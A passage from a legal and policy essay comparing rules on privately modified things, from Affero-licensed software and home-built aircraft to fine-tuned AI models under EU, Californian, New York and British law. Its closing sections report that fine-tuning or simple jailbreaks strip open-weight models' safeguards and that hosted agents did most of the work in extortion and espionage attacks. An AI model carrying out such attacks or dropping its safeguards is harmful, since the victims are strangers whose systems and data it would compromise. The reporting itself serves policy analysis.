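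The exemption had a larger gap, because people who use a program on someone else's server send it requests and receive results but don't get a copy. A company could therefore improve a GPL program, let the public use it online and never release the improvements. Programmers called this the "ASP loophole", after the application service providers that offered software this way.

The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains why developers of free programs were bothered when others ran modified versions on servers without releasing them. A program's original author can see another developer's changes and adopt them if the new version is released, but may never see the code if that developer only runs it on a server.

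### The Affero licence

In March 2002 the Free Software Foundation (2002) backed a new licence, the Affero General Public License, which added a rule for software that the public uses over a network. Section 13 of the Foundation's own version, the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), requires anyone who modifies a program to make the new version "prominently offer all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network" its source code as a free download.

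The Affero licence requires anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the code. This duty is separate from the licence's rules on conveying copies, and the definition of conveying still excludes network use. Someone who modifies an Affero program and uses it alone at home has no remote users, and so has nobody to offer the code to.

Some people who commented on a draft worried that "interacting" would include sending a request to a mail server as well as clicking on a web page. The Foundation replied in *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3*, a 2007 post signed "brett", that it intended this broad meaning, because a narrower rule might have loopholes or become obsolete when people invented new ways to use software remotely.

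The duty also applies only to someone who modifies the program. *Reading AGPL* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of a blogger who runs an Affero-licensed blog platform unchanged. Visitors interact with it over a network, but the blogger doesn't have to offer them the source code. Developers can partly prevent this by building a download link for the code into the original program. A blogger who removes the link has modified the program and must offer the code in some other way.

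A second gap appears when one person modifies the program and another runs it. If a friend adds a feature and privately gives the blogger the new version, the blogger can argue that section 13 doesn't apply because the friend made the change. Mitchell thinks a copyright owner would struggle to defeat that argument in court.

The Foundation could instead have put the duty on whoever runs the server. Mitchell suspects it avoided this because its first principle is that people may run a program for any purpose, and a condition on running a server would look like a restriction on use. A condition on modifying a program fitted its principles better. The Open Software License, by another lawyer, Larry Rosen, is more direct because it treats letting other people use a program over a network as distribution, whether or not anyone has modified it.

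### Objections to the Affero licence

Google forbids its employees to use code under the Affero licence (AGPL). Google's *AGPL Policy* argues that the licence would be extremely difficult to comply with, because much of the company's code is so closely integrated that a duty to publish one part could spread to other products. According to *the agpl radioactive by design*, the company has called its ban "aggressively-broad", so it is not a good guide to what the licence requires. Google also told The Register (2011) that the ban saved engineering time and that most Affero projects were of no use to it.

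In *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, DeVault (2020) accuses Google of discouraging the licence so that it can build on free software without sharing its changes. The two accounts are compatible. Compliance can be expensive for a company with closely connected code, and the licence's supporters wanted such companies to either publish their changes or use something else.

Some free-software advocates object instead that the licence limits people's freedom to adapt a program to their needs, as one contributor complained in a mailing-list discussion, FSFE's *GPL License with clause for Web use?*. Under the ordinary GPL, a programmer whose changes contain passwords or other confidential data can't share that version but can still run it for other people. Under the Affero licence, the programmer has to remove the confidential parts before letting anyone else use it over a network. Debian,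 a volunteer project that publishes a free operating system, nevertheless decided that the licence was consistent with its guidelines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Debian Takes AGPL Software into Main*.

Companies also make money from the Affero licence by offering a program under it and selling a separate commercial licence to customers who don't want to share their code. *AGPL is usually about free riding, not fragmentation or adoption* (2012) takes this as a sign that the aim is often to stop people from using a program without contributing code or money.

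The licence also does little for people who use a program over a network. The GNU Project concedes that users who have the source code still can't control what happens on the server, or learn from the code what other software there may be examining their data. People affected by a program they don't use get even less. If a company runs a modified program that scores loan applications, and only its own staff interact with it, the licence gives the applicants no right to see the code. Enforcement also normally depends on copyright owners, who may not know that a modified version exists.

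### Home-built radio devices

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires many electronic devices to go through an authorisation process, which checks that they meet technical limits on the radio energy they give off. A hobbyist can skip this under 47 CFR 15.23, which eCFR's *Home-built devices* reproduces from the federal regulations. The exemption has three conditions:

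- the builder doesn't market the devices
- the builder doesn't make them from a kit
- the builder makes no more than five, for personal use

The limit of five devices, like the household allowance for beer, is a quantity officials can check. A hobbyist who builds a sixth device loses the exemption even if all six stay at home.

The kit condition is the reverse of Colorado's gun law, which lets people finish kits but not work from raw material, though both rules seem to rely on kit sellers to do checks. A company that sells hundreds of identical radio kits can afford to have the design tested. Hobbyists can't easily do the FCC's measurements, so under the rule they are expected to use good engineering practice to meet the technical standards as far as practicable.

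The exemption removes the paperwork, but a separate rule, 47 CFR 15.5, still forbids the operator to cause harmful interference to other people. The operator must stop using the device if the FCC reports that it is causing such interference. The rule also applies to shop-bought devices, whether or not the operator was careless.

A duty of this kind works because interference usually stops when the device is switched off. A neighbour notices it and an engineer can trace the signal to its source, so the FCC can let people build first and respond to complaints later. Waiting for complaints would be much riskier with something that could kill people or that carried on after its owner switched it off.

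### Amateur-built aircraft

A home-built aircraft can kill people, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks it before it flies. The provision for amateur builders is still 14 CFR 21.191(g), though the agency overhauled many of its small-aircraft rules in 2025. It covers aircraft whose builders made "the major portion" themselves, "solely for their own education or recreation", according to eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*.

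The major portion means more than half of the fabrication and assembly work. Builders can use kits and buy engines, propellers and wheels. In an example from the FAA's *Certification and Operation of Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2009), a kit manufacturer does 40% of the work and the builder does 51%, which leaves up to 9% for a paid helper. Someone who hires another person to build the whole aircraft doesn't qualify.

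Building the aircraft is itself largely unregulated. The FAA doesn't approve amateur designs, because they are too varied for it to set standards, and it doesn't normally inspect an aircraft during construction. KITPLANES (2026), a magazine for builders, confirms that amateur-built aircraft have no mandatory design or production standard. A person can therefore build a dangerous aircraft at home without breaking these rules.

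The owner needs a certificate to fly it, however. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft* asks for:

- the aircraft's registration
- the builder's log
- photographs or drawings
- a notarised statement that the aircraft is eligible
- a letter setting out the plan for test flights

An inspector then examines the finished aircraft. If it passes, the FAA issues an experimental certificate with limits on where and how the owner may fly.

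The limits on homebuilt aircraft are strictest at first. During phase 1, pilots must show that the aircraft can fly safely, which usually takes 25 to 40 flight hours (Spangler, 2021, *FAA Offers Homebuilders a Flight Test Carrot*). They may test it only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic (eCFR, *Flight test areas*). In practice, the phase 2 limits allow flights over densely populated areas in most situations, as long as the pilot stays high enough to avoid endangering people below if the engine fails, according to *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?* by the EAA, an association of amateur builders. Since July 2026, the FAA has also been able to authorise some experimental aircraft to fly over such areas in every phase of a flight (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*).

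The FAA treats passengers differently from people on the ground. An aircraft with more than one seat must display a warning that it is "amateur-built and does not comply with Federal safety regulations" for standard aircraft. A passenger who reads the warning and gets in has accepted the risk, which is roughly what Mill meant by free and undeceived consent. People living under the flight path haven't accepted it, so the FAA protects them by restricting where the pilot can fly. The agency's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025) describes a general principle that certification should be more demanding for types of flying that expose the public to more risk.

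Selling the aircraft makes little difference to the rules. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, the certificate passes to the new owner with the aircraft and normally has no expiry date. The builder's motive matters during construction, since a business that builds aircraft for sale can't claim to build them solely for recreation. Once the aircraft is built, the flight limits apply to whoever flies it.

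This system is easier to enforce than a rule on guns or stills because aircraft are hard to hide. They need somewhere to take off, and they carry a registration number on the outside. The FAA does not need to monitor garages, because an owner who wants to fly an aircraft has to bring it out in public.

### Malicious software

A person can write a computer virus without harming anyone, but releasing it can harm thousands of strangers within hours. American and British law apply at different points in this process.

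The main US offence covering computer viruses is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, at 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(A). It applies to someone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. "Protected" computers include practically any computer connected to the internet. A programmer who writes a virus and keeps it on an isolated laptop has not committed this offence, because the virus has not been transmitted and has done no damage. Attempts are also illegal, so police can sometimes act before any damage occurs.

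Transmission is broader than distribution. An attacker who keeps a program at home and uses it to send destructive commands to a hospital's computers commits the offence without giving the hospital a copy of the program.

British law can apply before a harmful program is released. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or adapt a tool, including any program or electronic data, intending that someone will use it to break into or impair a computer. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A person who writes a virus at home to attack a company is guilty even if they never release it or damage anything, but they wouldn't be guilty if they wrote it to test a defence.

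Section 3A is harsher on suppliers than on makers. A maker must intend the tool to help someone commit an offence, but a supplier need only believe that someone is likely to use it that way. Obtaining a tool was originally an offence only if the person planned for someone to supply it to others. The British Parliament later closed this gap for private use by extending the offence to people who obtain a tool intending to use it themselves.

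Security researchers complain most about the rule on suppliers. They use many of the same programs as criminals, including password crackers and scanners that look for weaknesses in a network, and they publish sample attacks so that companies can test their own systems. Anyone who posts a popular tool like these online can be fairly sure that somebody will misuse it. The researchers fear that a court might treat that expectation as a belief that the tool is "likely" to be used in an offence, even if nearly everyone who downloads it has a good reason to.

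The complaint is stronger for publication than for private work. A researcher who makes a tool and keeps it is safe under section 3A unless prosecutors can prove a criminal purpose. Sending it to a trusted colleague is also unlikely to cause legal trouble. Posting it publicly is riskier, and the statute has no express exception for research. Since the Cox ruling, American copyright law has been more lenient toward suppliers who merely know about misuse.

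The American offence of damaging a computer requires intent, which protects most researchers, but other parts of the same Act punish accessing a computer without authorisation. A researcher who probes a company's website for flaws without asking may be breaking the law even if the company would benefit. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy didn't change the statute or prevent companies from suing.

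Relying on intent lets a legislature act before anyone gets hurt without banning useful tools. But intent is hard to prove, because a criminal's virus and a researcher's can be identical. Prosecutors need other evidence, such as messages about a target, and they are unlikely to find it until something gives them a reason to look. The American rule relies on damage, which is easier to prove than a plan, but by the time damage occurs the virus may have spread too far for anyone to recall it.

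| Thing | Trigger | What the maker can do before that | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program modified under the Affero licence | Interaction: other people use it over a network | Change it and run it alone | The maker must offer those users the source code |
| Home-built radio device | Emission: its signals cause harmful interference | Build and use up to five without authorisation | The operator must stop using it |
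| Amateur-built aircraft | Operation: someone flies it | Design and build it | The owner needs an inspection and a certificate, and must obey flight limits |
| Malicious software | Release that causes damage (US), or making it with criminal intent (UK) | Write and keep it (US), or write it for a lawful purpose (UK) | The offender can go to prison |

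## How does AI law treat a person who modifies a model and keeps it?

General AI laws in the European Union, California and New York place almost no duties on someone who modifies an AI model at home and keeps it. The EU mainly regulates people who supply AI or use it professionally, and the two American states regulate only companies that train the largest models. Those companies have duties even for models they never release. The clearest exception for individuals concerns sexual images of children, where the British Parliament has passed a law that will make it a crime merely to possess an AI tool built to produce them.

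### Supplying AI and using it in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a working product with a model inside it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights has altered a model, and once they connect it to software that performs a task, they also have a system.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers. A model's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Someone who keeps a modified model at home hasn't supplied it to anyone. Even a hobbyist who posts one online might argue that this isn't a commercial activity.

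As Andrš warned, the Act can also bind companies that never sell or release their AI. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to someone else for its first use, or for the supplier's own use. A company that builds a program to rank job applicants and runs it only in its own personnel department has put it into service, and so has a provider's duties.

The definition of putting into service covers only systems, but the Act's preamble partly extends it to models. If a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the preamble treats the model as on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. Ranking job applicants probably wouldn't qualify for the exception, because it affects people outside the company.

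Individuals have more freedom, because the Act's duties for deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) don't apply to people engaged in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The exclusion doesn't mention providers, so a person who builds a system for their own use could in theory still have a provider's duties. This should rarely matter, because the heaviest of these apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which people rarely do for personal purposes.

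As worded, the exclusion depends on why a person uses AI, regardless of whom they affect. Someone who runs a modified model at home to argue with thousands of strangers online for amusement isn't engaged in a professional activity, but the activity is hardly private. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with a similar exclusion in data protection law, for "purely personal or household" activities. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exclusion didn't cover a man who had put up a security camera after attacks on his home, because the camera also filmed the street and so pointed outwards from his private property. If judges interpreted the AI Act in the same way, people could lose the exclusion once their models started to affect strangers.

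### How much fine-tuning makes someone a provider?

Providers of general-purpose AI models must document how they trained them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. If every altered copy counted as a new model, anyone who fine-tuned a model and released it commercially could have the same duties as the original developer. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July.

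Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute, or computing work, used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances".

Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has about 8 billion weights and is small enough to run on a good home computer. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to produce the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

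- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- **One-third of that:** 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- **A typical fine-tune:** 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, used three times, make 15 million tokens, and 6 × 8 billion × 15 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The fine-tune uses a millionth of the original model's training compute, so it would have to be about 330,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Meta reported that training the model took 1.46 million hours of high-end AI chip time. At the same efficiency, one chip would finish the fine-tune in about an hour and a half but would need 55 years to reach the threshold. Someone could reach it sooner by renting many chips at $2 an hour each, for a total of about $1 million.

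The Commission's draft guidelines would have set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 6,100 chip-hours, or $12,000 at the same price. A determined hobbyist could have reached that, but few individuals will ever cross the final threshold.

Some developers don't reveal how much compute they used. The law firm Freshfields explains that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure should use a threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If Meta had kept its figures secret, the threshold for modifying Llama 3.1 8B would have been about one-seventh as high.

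Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters, though it is easier to measure than danger, just as gallons are easier to measure than a brewer's intentions. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and treats compute as only a rule of thumb. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals could make it much more dangerous while using far less compute than the threshold. A company that used half the original compute to teach a model Icelandic would cross the threshold, even if the model became no more dangerous.

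A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold for becoming a provider doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Meta trains Llama further, it therefore keeps its existing duties and doesn't acquire a second set.

Private modifiers have another protection, because the duties apply only to models on the market. Someone who spent $1 million on fine-tuning and kept the model for personal use would cross the compute threshold, but the duties wouldn't apply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but not people who aren't providers. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerns when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply,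 not private use.

### California regulates what large developers keep

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It covers "frontier developers", who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This threshold is about 140 times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B.

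The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning. The better reading is still that a hobbyist who downloads a model already above the limit and fine-tunes it for an hour doesn't inherit the original developer's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use".

One of the law's main duties applies only when a developer supplies a model to others. A frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions, before or at deployment. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so it includes letting customers use a model over the internet without giving them the weights.

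Large frontier developers have other duties even if they never release the model. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use of their models. The framework must cover how they review their safety measures before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they address the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

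All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents that happen inside the company. They must disclose whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition includes a model that a company merely keeps. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

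- giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California has rejected a private-use exemption for the largest developers. Distribution is a poor test of risk if a company can run thousands of copies of a powerful model on its own computers and give them access to its systems. But the state mainly requires these companies to assess and disclose the risks. They don't need a licence to train or use a model, and the public can't use California's public records law to obtain the summaries about internal use.

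California's SB 53 requires an AI company to assess how its own staff use an unreleased model, but it imposes no duties on a person who downloads an equally capable open-weight model, removes its refusals and runs it at home. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

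### New York, SB 1047 and federal law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies only to large frontier developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compares the two laws on this point. A New Yorker who fine-tunes a model at home therefore has no more obligations under the RAISE Act than a Californian has under SB 53.

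An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt more directly with modified models. Someone who fine-tuned a model covered by the bill would have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the altered copy would have counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm.

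SB 1047 would therefore have left hobbyists alone while making their suppliers responsible for some of what hobbyists might do. The federal rule on gun kits is similar, but a kit seller can meet its duties by running a background check on the buyer and putting a serial number on the frame. A developer that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them or what those people will do with them. Supporters of open-weight models feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing them.

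Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

None of these thresholds is anywhere near an ordinary fine-tune.

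| Rule | Compute needed to bring in a modifier | Compared with the example fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidelines | About 3 × 10²¹ operations | About 4,000 times as much |
| EU final guidelines, for Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 × 10²³ | About 330,000 times |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), for models it covered | 3 × 10²⁵, costing over $10 million | About 42 million times |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | About 140 million times |

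Federal law could displace the state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so blocking SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 also allows California to let developers report safety incidents under a federal requirement if it is at least as strict as the state's.

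### Britain bans possession of some AI tools

British law already makes it a crime to possess indecent photographs of children, including realistic images made on a computer. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to include model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

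The offence has no private-use exemption. A person commits it by fine-tuning an image model for this purpose, even before they produce any images or show the model to anyone. Someone who downloads the finished model commits it by keeping it.

The offence covers only things made or adapted for creating these images, so millions of people can legally keep general-purpose image models at home, even though someone could misuse them. Prosecutors may have trouble proving what a model was made or adapted for. A file name or the examples used for fine-tuning could make the purpose obvious, but a model trained on legal pornography that also happens to produce illegal images would be a harder case.

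The offence is stricter about possession than the British law on hacking tools, under which obtaining a tool is a crime only if the person has a criminal purpose. Under the new law, prosecutors don't have to prove that the owner of an image generator meant to use it.

The defendant has to prove any defence. People who received the tool without asking for it have a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. So do people who possessed or supplied it without knowing, or having cause to suspect, what it was, but this defence doesn't apply to making or adapting a tool. Further defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and work on behalf of Ofcom, the regulator for online safety. Internet companies that store a user's files aren't guilty if they don't know what the files are and remove them promptly once they find out.

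Researchers have no general defence. A company that wants to test whether a model can produce abuse images may need permission under another part of the Act. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers can authorise organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. An independent researcher working at home may find it harder to get permission than a large company would.

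The Act also extends the ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to advice on creating abuse images. Britain will therefore punish people for keeping certain instructions, whereas New Jersey's law on gun files punishes sharing the files but not keeping them.

In late August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked the new image-generator offence as not in force. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but ministers have to bring most of it into force through regulations. The first regulations started only certain provisions, on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

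Parliament chose a different rule for "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a guide for police, covers the offences of making and supplying these tools. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists adapting them and offering to supply them, but not possessing them. Someone who only downloads and keeps a finished tool would therefore not commit the offence, but someone who adapts a model at home for this purpose could.

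### The right to keep an obscene image at home

An American court has protected some private possession of AI-made abuse images. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be such images to a minor. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he installed the image model Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added software components that let it produce sexual images, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The Independent reported that police found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many depicting child sexual abuse.

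Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of children, distributing them, sending them to someone under 16 and possessing them. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed only the possession charge. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that decision on 25 August 2026.

The judges had to apply three older Supreme Court decisions to AI-made images. Obscenity is the legal term for sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment doesn't protect selling it, but treats keeping it at home differently.

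| Case | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films kept at home | States can't punish mere possession at home |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Photographs of real children | States can ban possession, even at home |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Images made without real children, whether or not they are obscene | Congress can't ban them merely because they appear to show children |
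| *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) | Obscene AI images that show no real child | Congress can't punish Anderegg for possessing them at home |

In *Stanley*, police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Supreme Court held that states can't dictate what people read or watch alone at home, and it rejected Georgia's argument that it was protecting the man's mind from the films. In *Osborne*, the Court let Ohio ban possession of child pornography because the state was protecting children. The photographs recorded their abuse, and buyers encouraged their exploitation.

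Anderegg's images fell between these cases because they were obscene but, as prosecutors conceded, didn't depict a real child. The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet and his laptop had crossed state lines. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, according to the text in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026).

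The government also argued that abusers could use AI images to groom children, that the images might normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators could no longer tell AI images from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected very similar arguments in 2002. It had left open the possibility that the government could show a much stronger link between computer-made images and abuse, but the appeals judges found that prosecutors had mostly repeated the earlier arguments. The judges looked at the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

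The judges followed the 2002 decision, but with "some misgivings" because the technology has changed so much. In a separate opinion, two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image models. If demand for AI images creates demand for real ones to train on, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

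The ruling's protection is narrow. Anderegg still faces a charge of producing the images, and the appeal didn't concern whether *Stanley* protects making them. Someone who generates an image on a laptop normally produces and possesses it at almost the same moment, so a right to keep the image is of little use if prosecutors can charge them with making it. *Stanley* mattered more when people bought films made by others.

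Receiving an image can also be a crime. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Eighth Circuit rejected a man's challenge to his conviction for receiving obscene drawings of children. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether or not the children in them are real. Receiving and possessing are separate offences, so this doesn't directly contradict *Anderegg*, but the two decisions leave few lawful ways to acquire an image that a person may lawfully keep.

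*Anderegg* is also about pictures rather than the model that made them. An American who keeps a modified model at home could try to rely on *Stanley*, but that case protects the freedom to read and watch what you like, so it is less helpful to someone whose model can break into other people's computers. A government that banned such a model would be trying to protect the owners of those computers, which is closer to Ohio's reason for banning photographs of abused children.

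### Why lawmakers included private possession

Protecting real children is the strongest reason for the law to cover private possession. The British government's factsheet notes that AI-made abuse images can show real children, for example when someone alters an ordinary photograph. The American decision in *Anderegg* doesn't cover such images, because prosecutors conceded that no real child appeared in Anderegg's. Britain's offence also covers tools whose images are entirely invented, because prosecutors don't have to show that a tool used pictures of real children.

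A private person also has almost no legitimate reason to own a tool built to make these images. Lawmakers who ban hacking tools or unmarked guns have to consider security researchers and hobbyists, but the public loses very little from a narrow ban on abuse-image generators. Those with a good reason to possess one are mainly investigators and model testers, and Britain has provided for some of them.

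The evidence that viewing such images causes people to abuse children is weaker. In one American study that the judges in *Anderegg* cited, about 44% of people convicted of possessing abuse images had also engaged in other aggravating conduct, before or at the same time. This doesn't show that the images caused the other conduct, and people the police catch may not be typical of everyone who has such images.

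Lawmakers may also have included possession because AI makes distribution less necessary. Someone who wanted abuse images used to have to get them from another person, which gave police a seller, a website or a message to investigate. A person with a suitable model can produce thousands of images without contacting anyone. Once police find the model, a possession offence lets them act without proving who made it or that its owner has shared anything.

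It is hard to know how many people do this. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for abuse images online, found 6,310 AI-made ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The charity counts only images it finds, so its figures don't measure what people make and keep. Police reportedly found 13,000 AI images on Anderegg's devices, about twice the charity's count for six months, though not all of them showed abuse.

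A possession offence doesn't solve the problem of finding these people. Police searched Anderegg's home because he had allegedly sent images to a minor on Instagram. If he had kept everything on his laptop, Meta would have had nothing to report.

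## What can one person do with a modified model and simple scaffolding?

One person with a downloaded model and ordinary software can attempt work that used to take a skilled team, including breaking into strangers' computers. In a test published in October 2026, an open-weight model worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. There are few documented attacks by people running such models themselves, but that may be because no company can see what a private copy does.

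### How scaffolding works

A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. If someone asks it about a bug in a program, it can suggest a fix but can't try it out. Scaffolding lets it keep working until the program runs.

The software mainly runs a loop. It gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, then sends back the result and prompts it again. This continues until the model returns a message that it has finished or the money runs out. The steps depend on tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser. To fix the bug, the model might run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, perhaps fifty times.

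A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software keeps notes on what the model has tried, and a new session can use them to continue the work days later. The software can also run many copies in parallel, with one dividing up the job and others checking the results. These copies are separate sessions that can share the same stored weights, so running 20 of them doesn't require storing the model 20 times.

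Scaffolding can greatly change what a model achieves. Mozilla used the model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser. Its report, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, credits the results partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of directing and combining them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and so benefits from alarm about attacks, but Mozilla's experience supports this claim.

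Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of any downloadable model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Some models hardly need altering. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, an American company whose Claude models compete with Z.ai's, published the paper, but the nonprofit SaferAI found something similar with the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's hacking or hazardous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A law that covered only modified models would miss people who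 run these models unchanged.

### Two attacks with hosted models

The two best-documented cases of attackers using AI agents involved Claude, which ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. In the first, a single criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that this affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000.

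The second operation was larger. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's software divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a way into a network, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing what it had found.

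Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the attack. Outside researchers have questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). The estimate also measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and the remaining 10% to 20% included deciding whom to attack and which stolen data to take.

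The two cases are good evidence that one person could attack many organisations in a month and direct hours of work with a few minutes of attention. They are much weaker evidence about private modification, because neither attacker altered a model's weights or ran the model privately. Anthropic noticed what they were doing and banned their accounts. A private copy of an open-weight model would probably have been less capable, but there would have been no account to ban. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private models could let criminal groups manage teams of hacking agents in the same way.

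The espionage group was also well funded and built its own scaffolding, so its results don't show what an amateur could do. But most of its hacking tools were standard open-source programs, and it mainly added software to connect them to Claude.

### Attackers who run the model themselves

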